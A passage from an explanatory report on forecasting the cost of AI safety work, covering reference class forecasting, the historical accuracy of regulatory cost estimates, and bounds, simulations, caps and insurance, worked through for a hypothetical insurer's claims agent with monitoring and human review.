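The researchers then searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents to the 59 that had scored 7 or more, and found one for each in the same organisation or industry. One manager said he had given a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package because it was the first in the Czech Republic, although his company had already installed the package in nearly 1,000 places.

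Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that believing a project is unique causes overruns, because managers who think they have nothing to learn from others don't try to. That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. A manager whose project has already gone badly has a good reason to call it unique, and the researchers don't report when the managers gave their scores. A precedent in the same industry may also have been much easier than the manager's own project.

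Their practical advice is sounder. When a project has no close match, they suggest breaking it into parts that do. For example, a team testing a model for an ability that no earlier model had can't look up what such tests cost in the past. But it still has to hire specialists, build a secure test environment and buy computing, and other people have records of what those cost.

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay into a fund for decommissioning its plants, but Flyvbjerg had no data on decommissioning. The official proposed using his figures for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum, assuming that dismantling reactors would be riskier, and raising the payments as Sweden learned more. Researchers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants now also borrow reference classes from other fields.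 *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) questions whether risk patterns carry over between fields, but calls borrowing the only practical way to get an evidence-based correction.

### Which past projects resemble AI safety work

A good reference class has to resemble the work being estimated and have enough recorded outcomes. The figures below come from the Oxford Olympics study, which compares 25 types of project.

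| Class | What it resembles | Projects | Mean overrun | Within budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | Building monitors, logs and test software | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Nuclear decommissioning | Retiring a system safely | 29 | 48% | 21% | 38% |
| Certifying safety-critical software | Evaluations and audits | Not listed | – | – | – |
| Drug-safety monitoring | Watching for rare harms after release | Not listed | – | – | – |
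| Content moderation | Automated flags and human review | Not listed | – | – | – |

IT projects have by far the best data and are a sensible reference class for any work that involves writing software, but they are a poor guide to the cost of human review, which depends on traffic and flag rates.

Content moderation is the closest match for that part of the work. Software flags posts, people check them, and the rules keep changing, much as the rules for an AI agent do. Drug-safety monitoring is similar in a different way, because a company has to keep looking for rare harms for as long as it sells the product. In certification, a developer has to give evidence to an outside body and provide more when the software changes. To use any of the three, an estimator needs old budgets and final accounts from the companies that did the work. A platform's current spending on moderators is not enough,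 because the estimator also needs to know what the platform had expected to spend.

Nuclear decommissioning projects have a lower mean overrun than IT projects, but the typical project overruns more. Only 21% stayed within budget, compared with 59% of IT projects. An estimator who used decommissioning as the reference class for AI safety work would expect moderate overruns on nearly every project, whereas one who used IT would expect most projects to stay within budget and a few to overrun severely. Decommissioning also resembles AI safety work only loosely. Both come at the end of a system's life and have to satisfy regulators, but switching off a claims agent and deleting its records involves no radiation.

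Small differences between reference classes can change an estimate a lot. Nuclear waste storage is similar to decommissioning, but its mean overrun, based on only 23 projects, is 238%, which would raise the worked example from $4.9 million to $11.2 million. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) used a broader class of 216 projects and found an overrun of 67% at P50 and 202% at P80. A broader class makes the percentiles steadier, but its projects have less in common with the one being estimated.

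Repetition may be a better guide to overruns than subject matter. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares projects built from repeated modules with all other types, using a sample of 11,011 projects. Of the modular projects, 8.3% went more than 50% over budget, compared with 18.7% of the others. The distribution of overruns among the others had such a heavy tail that it had no finite mean, so the average overrun would tend to keep rising as researchers added more projects. The tenth run of an existing test suite is modular in this sense, so it deserves a smaller uplift than a developer's first laboratory trial with human participants, which is not modular, even though both are evaluations.

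### Building costs and running costs

Most of these records stop when the project is finished and the system goes into use. The 2022 IT study explicitly excludes maintenance, operations and reinvestment. In the worked example, the first evaluation and retirement together cost $500,000. The other $2.8 million, or 85% of the base estimate, is made up of costs that recur every year while the agent is in use. Applying an IT uplift to the whole $3.3 million therefore uses a record of building costs to correct an estimate that consists mostly of running costs.

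The error could be in either direction. A mistake in estimating a running cost recurs every year. If the flag rate is 3% instead of 2%, human review costs $60,000 a year more than planned, or $300,000 over five years. But the insurer will see this in its first year's accounts and may be able to fix it, whereas a city halfway through building a tunnel has fewer options. If a better monitor brings the rate back to 2% from the second year, the overrun is $60,000 plus the price of the improvement.

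Five years is long enough for the work to change. The developer may retire the model, a regulator may ask for more audits, or new kinds of misuse may require a second monitor. Decades of operation would bring more such changes, but a reference class of projects that ended at handover includes none of them.

### What an estimator can do now

Until better records exist, an estimator can split the total cost into parts and use a different reference class for each. Two of the uplifts below are real averages from the Oxford table. The other two are invented, because finding the real figures would take records from moderation companies and past audit contracts.

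| Part | Base estimate | Class | Mean overrun | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and re-evaluation | $1,300,000 | IT projects | 73% | $2,249,000 |
| Monitor and human review | $650,000 | Content moderation | 40% (invented) | $910,000 |
| Outside audits | $750,000 | Past audit contracts | 10% (invented) | $825,000 |
| Incidents | $500,000 | None | – | $500,000 |
| Retirement | $100,000 | Nuclear decommissioning | 48% | $148,000 |
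| Total | $3,300,000 | | 40% | $4,632,000 |

The total is about $1.1 million lower than if the IT average were applied to everything. The table uses means because means can be added and percentiles generally can't. If the parts' costs vary independently, they are unlikely to all reach their P80 at once, so the sum of five P80s is usually higher than the P80 of the total.

When an estimate is split into parts, the overruns in those parts may not be independent. One model update could make the old tests obsolete, raise the flag rate and break the monitor. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think links of this kind explain the extreme overruns in IT. In a simulation, they gave an imaginary system 300 components. About half had no links, one was linked to 75 others and another to 25. They let one random component overrun and passed the overrun on to every component that depended on it. Over 5,000 runs,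 the totals roughly followed a power law, even though the size of the original overrun came from a flat distribution. The researchers chose the links and the range of overruns themselves, so the simulation shows only that such links could produce the pattern. That is still a good reason to compare the split estimate with one for the whole project and to explain any large difference.

The estimator should also give a wider range than the borrowed reference class suggests. Even within IT, the average private project in the 2022 study cost 1.4 times its estimate, and the average public one cost 2.1 times. For the claims agent, that gives a range of $4.6 million to $6.9 million, with no allowance for AI safety being riskier than ordinary software. If it probably is riskier, it makes sense to follow the Swedish approach of treating the IT figure as a floor and revising it every year.

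The most useful step is to write forecasts down now, which costs almost nothing. Each record should include the base estimate and its date, what it covers, and the expected traffic, flag rate, review time and number of model updates. The operator can then add the actual figures each year. Without the recorded assumptions, nobody can tell later whether an overrun came from a bad forecast or from a busier system.

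Voluntary sharing may not produce enough records. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes getting good projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part of the method. Only 8% of the firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached for the IT study took part. Of the 5,392 projects in their full sample, 2,653 came from US government agencies, which are legally required to report their estimated and actual IT costs and had to release them on request. A regulator that wanted a reference class for AI safety could likewise ask for estimated and actual costs.

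Records of past projects can improve estimates even when they don't lower costs. Olympic organisers have passed knowledge from host to host since Sydney in 2000, and overruns fell until 2008 but then rose again. An estimator needs only to know what happened, so a record of large overruns is as useful as a record of small ones. If 30 operators wrote down five-year forecasts at the start of 2027, they would have a small reference class of first-year results in 2028 and of complete results in 2032, as long as they also kept the records of systems shut down early.

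## Outcomes of past regulation: forecasts that ran too high

Unlike builders, regulators tend to overestimate what a rule will cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' forecasts for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of the same rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

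### Total cost and unit cost

The three economists worked at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) examined 25 rules individually. Ten came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries. The rules included the phase-out of leaded petrol, a limit on cotton dust in textile mills and a charge for driving into central Singapore.

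The study used only forecasts by government agencies, because industry has an obvious reason to exaggerate costs. It included direct costs, such as buying and running equipment, but not managers' time or disrupted production. A forecast counted as accurate if the later estimate of the cost was within 25% of it, or within the forecast's own error range.

| Forecast of | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
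|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | – |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

A forecast can be right about the total cost of a regulation, too high on the cost per factory and too low on the cost per unit of emissions cut. In one hypothetical case, a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each and to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25 each. That is $20 million for a cut of 7,500 units a day, or about $2,670 per unit. But there turn out to be 200 factories, which each emitted only 50 units a day to begin with and each spend $100,000, half the forecast, to get down to 25. The total is still $20 million, but the cut is only 5,000 units a day, so each unit costs $4,000.

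The two federal agencies' unit cost forecasts show no clear bias. EPA's were too high for three rules and too low for four, and OSHA's were too high for three and too low for two. State and foreign agencies overestimated in six of seven cases. Forecasts were also too high for seven of the eight rules that used tradable permits, charges or similar incentives. Such rules are rare, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that economists study them disproportionately often because they like the method and the data are easier to get. The sample may therefore overstate how often regulators overestimate costs.

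### Why rules cost less than expected

Companies often find cheaper ways to comply. Analysts who forecast the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide under a 1990 US law assumed that scrubbers, which clean a power station's smoke, would remove 80 to 85% of the gas, but they typically removed about 95%. After OSHA limited exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, a new production process came on the market within a year, and direct costs were only 20 to 25% of the forecast. Sometimes no new technology is necessary. Before the US limited a toxic chemical called hexachlorobenzene in cattle, officials expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and destroyed only three.

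Such savings depend on how much choice a rule leaves companies. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) notes that when EPA reappraised a mercury rule, it stressed the value of letting companies choose how to comply. If an AI rule required operators to catch a certain share of dangerous cases, they could use a cheaper monitor, like the probe Anthropic used to cut its computing costs. They would not have that option if the rule required a person to spend six minutes on every case.

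Some forecasts include work that companies would have done anyway. OSHA overestimated the number of workers affected by its cotton dust rule, and textile mills then modernised to compete with foreign producers, which also reduced the dust. OMB, the White House office that reviews new rules, puts the forecast for the textile industry at five times the eventual cost in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*.

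Agencies also soften rules before the rules take effect. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules in which agencies made cost-saving changes to all 12 during drafting. They believe that agencies often don't update the cost estimate afterward, especially when a change comes days before publication, but admit that their evidence is anecdotal.

Much of the data comes from the companies that will have to comply, either directly or through consultants who used to work in the industry. Even honest companies can produce a high figure, because an engineer asked about a rule that may never pass will probably quote the price of an existing product instead of spending weeks looking for something cheaper. Overestimates also get less attention, since companies complain when an estimate is far too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain when it is far too high.

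### Low spending can mean low compliance

Agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules in the working paper, but they overestimated the unit cost of only seven of those rules and underestimated it for three. One of the three was OSHA's 1975 rule on coke oven emissions. Industry spent far less than OSHA had expected, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply.

OSHA's 1978 rule on lead also cost less than forecast, because companies mostly relied on hygiene and protective gear for workers instead of installing the air-cleaning equipment the agency had expected. These measures did protect workers, but in 1994 lead exposure still exceeded the legal limit.

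The same thing could happen to the insurer's claims agent. Suppose the insurer forecasts that people will review 20,000 cases a year at $6 each, for a total of $120,000, but they review only 8,000 at $7.50 each, for a total of $60,000. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that oversight was cheap, even though each review cost 25% more than forecast and nobody looked at the other 12,000 cases.

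Harrington and colleagues count the forecasts of total cost for coke ovens and lead as too high, because companies spent less. OMB counts both as too low, because the equipment turned out not to be feasible and the true cost of meeting the rules as written was higher than OSHA had thought. OMB's reading is more useful for a safety budget, which has to pay for the promised protection.

### Are the forecasts really biased?

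OMB's review covers 47 federal rules, including 15 of the 28 in the published study. The cost forecast was too high for 16 rules, too low for 12 and accurate for 12. The other seven had no later cost estimate. The small excess of overestimates comes entirely from one study of energy standards for household appliances. Without that study's six rules, 12 cost forecasts were too high and 12 too low. The imbalance was much larger for benefits, with 19 forecasts too high and two too low.

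Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, later summarised 34 comparisons from 24 regulations and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The project had planned to study entire classes of rules to avoid picking unusual cases, but the data weren't good enough.

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, Simpson (2011), an economist at the EPA, doubts that counting the forecasts that were too high can show bias, because costs may be skewed. As with IT projects, a few rules may turn out far more expensive than expected. For example, suppose a regulator forecasts $100 million for each of ten rules. If nine cost $75 million and the tenth costs $325 million, nine of the ten forecasts were too high, but the total was still the $1 billion the regulator expected.

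Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, and the regulator forecasts $100 million, which is right on average. The average ratio is:

½ × (100 ÷ 50) + ½ × (100 ÷ 150) ≈ 1.33

This makes an unbiased forecast look a third too high.

Simpson instead tested whether actual costs rose one for one with forecasts. Despite the earlier surveys, he found only 18 rules with usable figures for both, eight of them Dutch. For each extra dollar in the forecast, the actual cost rose by about 95 cents, with a margin of error of roughly 18 cents. That is consistent with unbiased forecasts, but also with actual costs a fifth below them. In the published version, Simpson (2014) warns that failing to find bias in so little data is not strong evidence that there is none. Individual forecasts were often badly wrong, ranging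 from about a fifth of the actual cost to 11 times as much.

His argument about skewed costs depends on some rules costing far more than expected. OMB's list contains little evidence of this. Its largest underestimate of known size is a factor of two, for an extra brake light on cars, while its largest overestimate is a factor of 24, for a pesticide used on strawberries. But Morgenstern describes a US renewable fuel rule under which the price of credits companies had to buy rose as much as 1,400% above EPA's cost estimate. Speculation probably explains some of that, but even typical prices were well above the estimate. A survey of a few dozen rules could easily miss such cases.

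This record doesn't justify lowering every regulatory cost forecast by a standard amount, but it is evidence against raising them by one. It also covers only the costs that agencies count. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) contrasts OMB's estimate of $34 billion to $39 billion a year for federal regulation with a $1 trillion estimate made by a different method. OMB's figure omits a great deal, so a forecast can be accurate for every cost it includes and still leave out much of what a rule costs.

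### Who made the estimate, and why

Harrington and colleagues point out that a government agency and its contractor share an interest in making a project bigger and keeping attention away from its rising costs. A company facing a new rule, however, usually wants less regulation, so it gains from a high cost estimate.

Industry's own forecasts also tended to run too high. Simpson describes a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of 12 environmental and workplace rules, using mainly industry figures. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. A 1980 study for EPA compared industry's forecasts with the agency's own on five rules and found that industry had overestimated the investment needed for four of them and EPA for three.

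Before choosing a correction, a forecaster should ask who made the base estimate and what they stood to gain from it. If a project team made it to win approval, the forecaster should look for an uplift. If a company made it to fight a rule, the forecaster should look for cheaper ways to comply and for work the company already does.

EPA and OSHA are exceptions to this rule. An agency that wants to pass a regulation has a reason to underestimate its cost, but these two did not do so consistently. One likely reason is that the affected companies were ready to challenge a low figure. The forecaster should therefore also ask whether anyone with the opposite motive has checked the estimate.

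Some companies welcome regulation. DuPont owned patents on several substitutes for CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, so it may have seen the phase-out of CFCs as a chance to gain market share. A large AI developer might likewise support a requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford, and would then have a reason to understate its cost.

Honest estimates can also be too low when the buyer picks the lowest one, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose three suppliers estimate the cost of a monitor for an insurer. The true cost is $100,000 for each, but their estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between $80,000 and $120,000. The lowest of the three will average $90,000, so an insurer that picks it should expect to pay 11% more than the estimate.

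### A voluntary programme with both motives

Inside a company, both motives can affect the same decision. Imagine that a safety team proposes to check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The team wants approval, so it has a reason to estimate low. The product team would have to wait for the checks, so it has a reason to estimate high. Their yearly estimates, all invented, might look like this:

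| Item | Safety team | Product team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $50,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Human review | $120,000 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Delay and lost business | $20,000 | $500,000 | $480,000 |
| Total | $190,000 | $860,000 | $670,000 |

The teams' motives suggest which way each column is likely to be wrong, but not what the programme will cost. Using the midpoint, $525,000, would reward whichever team exaggerated more, so it is better to go through the items one at a time. The teams nearly agree on computing, so their motives hardly matter there. Delay accounts for 72% of the difference, and the company can measure it by checking a random half of the agent's cases for a few weeks and comparing them with the rest. If the trial gives yearly costs of $55,000 for computing, $200,000 for review and $100,000 for delay, the estimate becomes $355,000. Both teams would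 then have been wrong in the expected direction, but the product team's error would have been three times as large.

Motives can also change once the programme has approval. The safety team may gain from a high figure when it asks for next year's staff, and executives may want one to show customers how much they spend on safety. The forecaster therefore needs to know the date of the estimate and the decision it was made for. The product team could also make the programme look cheap by skipping checks, so the company should report the share of cases checked along with the cost.

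### No outcomes yet for AI law

Nobody can yet run this comparison for the EU's main AI rules. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, and the European Commission plans to evaluate the Act in 2029. By the end of that year, companies will have had about two years' experience with the duties that start in 2027 and less than a year and a half with those that start in 2028. Even the earlier duties won't have a five-year record until the end of 2032.

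There is little data on what the parts of the EU AI Act already in force have cost. Since February 2025, companies have had to make sure their employees understand AI, but the answers about this duty in the Commission's survey were too vague to test its staff's assumption that compliance costs €1,000 per company.

For now, a forecaster can judge the figures for high-risk systems only by who produced them. Renda and colleagues worked for the Commission, which wanted the Act, so the main worry is that their estimate is too low, and most of its gaps suggest the same. The 34% that the Commission's staff added for missing standards may be too high, because the Commission was using it to argue for a postponement.

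Postponement may itself reduce the cost by giving companies more time to find cheaper methods. Chemical companies used the two years that regulators spent drafting the US rule on CFCs to develop alternatives. But total spending could also fall because companies decide that their systems aren't high-risk or regulators don't enforce the duties. To identify the reason for a fall, the Commission would need to know how many systems are covered, how many comply and how much compliance costs per system. It would also need to survey existing testing and oversight before December 2027, because it will be much harder afterwards to establish what companies would have done without the law.

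## Setting bounds when a single figure cannot be defended

Without a record of past outcomes, an estimator often can't defend a single figure for the cost of a safety measure, but may still be able to defend a limit on it. Contracts an organisation has already signed set a floor. Low and high values for the uncertain inputs give a range. A ceiling can come from a budget or rule that stops work when the money runs out, or from the value of the harm the work prevents.

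### Floors from existing commitments

Suppose the insurer in the worked example has paid $400,000 for the first evaluation, has signed a five-year audit contract that it can't cancel, and will have to pay $100,000 to retire the agent whenever it stops. Even if it switched the agent off tomorrow, it would pay:

$400,000 + $750,000 + $100,000 = $1.25 million

This floor holds only if the auditor's full fee is unavoidable. If the auditor would accept half its fee to end the contract early, the floor drops to $875,000.

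Anthropic's computing agreements set a far larger floor, but they cover more than safety work. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was firmly committed, which puts the floor at roughly $414 billion. MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion can't serve as a floor because it includes spending that may never happen.

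Multiplying $414 billion by a reported safety share does not give a reliable lower bound on safety spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week in July 2026, and 6% of $414 billion would be about $25 billion. But the 6% covers one week and excludes the computing that serves customers, and the article mentions no obligation to keep the share at that level.

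A public promise is weaker than a contract, so a forecaster should count it as a floor only if someone can enforce it. For example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

### A range from low and high inputs

For the claims agent, three inputs are especially uncertain. The table shows how the five-year total of $3.3 million changes when each one takes its low or high value and the others stay the same. The ranges are invented.

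| Input | Base | Low | High | Change at low value | Change at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | –$0.5 million | +$2.0 million |
| Flag rate | 2% | 1% | 6% | –$0.3 million | +$1.2 million |
| Model updates a year | 3 | 2 | 6 | –$0.3 million | +$0.9 million |
| All three | | | | –$1.1 million | +$4.1 million |

The total therefore runs from $2.2 million to $7.4 million. The low end is above the $1.25 million floor because it assumes the insurer keeps the agent running for all five years.

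The range is only as good as the inputs. Nosbisch (2025), in *Implementing GAO Best Practices*, advises estimators to document the sources behind their ranges and not to use arbitrary percentages. If the insurer in the example varied every input by 20%, model updates would change the total by $180,000, the flag rate by $120,000 and incidents by $100,000. This reverses the ranking in the table, because a uniform percentage makes the largest item look the most uncertain.

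The ranking shows which inputs matter most, but not which ones the insurer can estimate better. A trial of a few weeks would give a good estimate of the flag rate. Incidents matter more, but they are too rare for such a trial to reveal much about them.

The $7.4 million figure assumes an average of 0.5 incidents a year, or 2.5 over five years, so it isn't a worst case either. If incidents occur at random at that rate, there is an 11% chance of five or more in that period, which would raise the total to at least $9.9 million.

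The table also holds traffic constant. If the number of cases grows by 50% a year, the agent handles about 13.2 million cases over five years instead of 5 million. Each case costs 13 cents for the monitor and human review, so the base total rises by:

8.19 million extra cases × $0.13 ≈ $1.06 million

At a 6% flag rate, each extra case costs 37 cents, so the same growth adds about $3.0 million and brings the high total to $10.4 million. Inputs that multiply each other, as traffic and the flag rate do, need to be tested together as well as one at a time.

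### Simulation with linked inputs

A range does not show how likely its ends are. An estimator can find out by running a simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, adds up the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the totals gives the P50, the P80 or any other percentile.

The result depends heavily on whether the inputs move together. For the claims agent they probably do, since a model update can raise both the flag rate and the number of incidents. A simulation that draws each input separately will often pair a high flag rate with few incidents, so their effects on the total partly cancel out.

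For the next table, we assume that values near each input's base value are the most likely, and that likelihood falls steadily towards either end of the input's range.

| | P50 | P80 | P95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs vary independently | $4.3 million | $4.9 million | $5.5 million |
| Inputs always rise and fall together | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $6.4 million |

The average is $4.3 million whether the inputs are independent or fully linked. That is $1 million above the base estimate because every input has more room to rise than to fall. But an insurer that assumed independence would see only a 5% chance that $5.5 million would be too little, whereas the chance would be about 17% if the inputs were fully linked.

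Cost estimators have long known about this problem. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, warns that leaving out correlation means assuming independence, which significantly underestimates total risk. In an aircraft production example from GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements*, adding a 90% correlation between related parts raised the P50 by only $1 million, from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, but raised the P80 by $24 million.

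Nobody has measured these correlations for AI safety work. GAO considers a nominal figure better than none and cites a US handbook that recommends 0.3, where 0 means no linear link and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.3, the P80 for the claims agent would be about $5.0 million.

GAO also describes simulating the causes directly, which avoids guessing at correlations. The insurer could include an event such as "an update changes how the agent reads claims" that raises the flag rate, the incident rate and the cost of re-evaluation whenever it occurs. The insurer would still have to guess how often such updates happen, but claims staff can discuss and check that guess more easily than a correlation of 0.3.

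### What a cap does

The insurer could also cap its spending in advance, for example by limiting human review to 3,000 hours a year. At a 6% flag rate, the monitor flags 60,000 cases a year, which would take 6,000 hours to review. The cap saves $180,000 a year, or $900,000 over five years, and lowers the high total from $7.4 million to $6.5 million.

But 30,000 flagged cases a year now have no reviewer. If they wait, the queue reaches 150,000 cases after five years. If the agent refuses them all and most are harmless, the insurer loses up to $60,000 a year at the $2 a case assumed earlier, and some customers don't get their claims paid.

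If the cases pass unchecked, the risk becomes uncertain instead of the spending. Suppose 1,000 of the 60,000 flagged cases are dangerous and reviewers would catch 90% of them. Skipping a random half lets another 450 dangerous cases through each year, so the cap saves $400 per additional dangerous case. If such a case costs more than $400 on average, the cap loses money overall. Reviewing the most suspicious cases first would reduce the damage.

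Traffic growth makes this worse. If traffic rises by 50% a year, the monitor flags about 304,000 cases in the fifth year, and reviewers have time for only one in ten.

A stricter rule would stop the agent itself. With a lifetime budget of $5 million, including $100,000 set aside for retirement, the insurer would reach the limit after about three years and three months in the high case. It would stay within budget but lose the agent for the remaining 21 months, and with it about $3.5 million of completed work. The ceiling also works only if managers enforce it, and they will be under pressure to raise it instead.

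Gan models a similar trade-off for a whole AI developer. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how far AI progress may slip, and the developer shifts computing to safety research within those limits. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of their services during the period of fastest progress. These probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, but they show that limiting customers' losses still leaves whatever risk that amount of safety research can't remove.

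### A ceiling from what safety is worth

The value of preventing harm can also limit spending, since nobody should pay more for a reduction in risk than it is worth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies to companies a result that the economists Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. Under certain assumptions about how spending lowers risk, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The claims agent's base estimate, excluding incidents, is $2.8 million, which could be the right amount under this rule only if the insurer would otherwise expect to lose at least $7.6 million.

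For a whole country, the best-known attempt comes from Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much income people should give up now to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In his model, society chooses the spending x that maximises:

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

The first term is the satisfaction people get from consuming what remains of their income, y, after they pay for safety. V is the value of their lives after the danger has passed, β discounts it because it comes later, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. Spending lowers that chance, with diminishing returns:

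δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. Society should keep spending until the harm from giving up one more dollar of consumption equals the benefit of the extra chance of survival it buys.

In the baseline, Jones sets the risk at 1% over a decade. He assumes that spending could remove half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy and about 180 times yearly consumption per person. He gives no weight to future generations.

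| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. At 80%, less money removes most of the risk, so the best share is lower than in the baseline.

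Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. In 33.1% of runs it was zero, because the risk was too low or spending did too little to reduce it. He told Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but added, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is."

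Other economists and philosophers have reached similar conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid a risk of about 1%. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

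### Objections to Jones's figures

The baseline result in the March 2025 version of Jones's paper is hard to reconcile with the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years, so people would pay more than twice what they gain. A likely reason is that the model compares the full benefit with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years. If so, the simulated average of 8.1% is also too high.

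Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This is an upper bound for removing the whole risk, and a programme that removed a third of the risk would be worth a third as much.

The same arithmetic can be used to test the 1% recommendation. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, said that anyone making such an argument has to model how much risk each dollar removes, and that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse.

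In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly but doubts that people value avoiding extinction as highly as Jones assumes. She looked at US spending on asteroid defense. On a generous count, $3 billion lowered the ten-year chance of a strike that would devastate the US by about 0.0012 percentage points. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. At that value, spending 1% of GDP for ten years would have to lower the risk by 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than the entire risk in Jones's baseline.

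Government spending may not reflect what citizens would want, though. Chevalier notes that the public generally favours asteroid defence and may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also benefit from each other's spending without paying, so each may spend less than its citizens would agree to in a joint effort.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, argues that Covid restrictions had clear costs and prevented identifiable deaths, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Many proposals would also slow AI development, so their cost includes lost progress as well as spending. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that a dramatic slowdown is the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI, and that it won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, there may be no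 useful way to spend a safety budget of $310 billion.

Even a perfect version of Jones's model would estimate what safety is worth, not what it will cost. A family might reasonably pay $1,000 for a smoke alarm that a shop sells for $20. The $1,000 limits what the family should pay but doesn't predict the price. We can't infer the cost of adequate safety from current spending either. DT Next's *Future-proofing* cites an estimate that in 2024 the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI. That figure comes from grant databases, so it may leave out much of what developers spend on their own staff.

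### Reserves, staged approval and insurance

An organisation that accepts a range still has to decide how it will pay if costs end up near the top. The simplest method is a reserve. If the insurer budgets $3.3 million and wants to cover the P80 with fully linked inputs, it needs a reserve of $2.0 million. This assumes that the money will still be available in year four, and it wouldn't cover the $7.4 million case.

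The insurer could commit less money at once by approving only the first evaluation and one year of operation, which cost $960,000 in the base case, and then re-estimating the rest. By then it would know the flag rate. If that rate stays the same, the range for the remaining four years narrows from about $4.2 million to $3.0 million. The insurer would learn much less about incidents, because even at the high rate of 0.5 a year, there is a 61% chance of none in the first year.

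Re-estimating helps only if stopping is still practical. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff may have to approve the second year whatever it costs. The new estimate also has to be good. GAO's *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization’s Estimating Guidance* describes a 2010 order that required independent cost estimates at two decision points for US Energy Department projects of $100 million or more. GAO found that this was the only one of GAO's 12 recommended steps that the order required. It left out others, such as analysing risk and documenting the estimate.

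Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a known premium. If the claims agent's operator could buy full cover for incidents at $150,000 a year, also an invented price, the base total would rise from $3.3 million to $3.55 million, but the range would narrow from $2.2–7.4 million to about $2.95–5.65 million. At the base rate of 0.1 incidents a year, the operator would pay $50,000 a year more than its expected losses to avoid the worst outcomes. At 0.2 a year, the average in the simulation above, it would pay $50,000 a year less than its expected losses.

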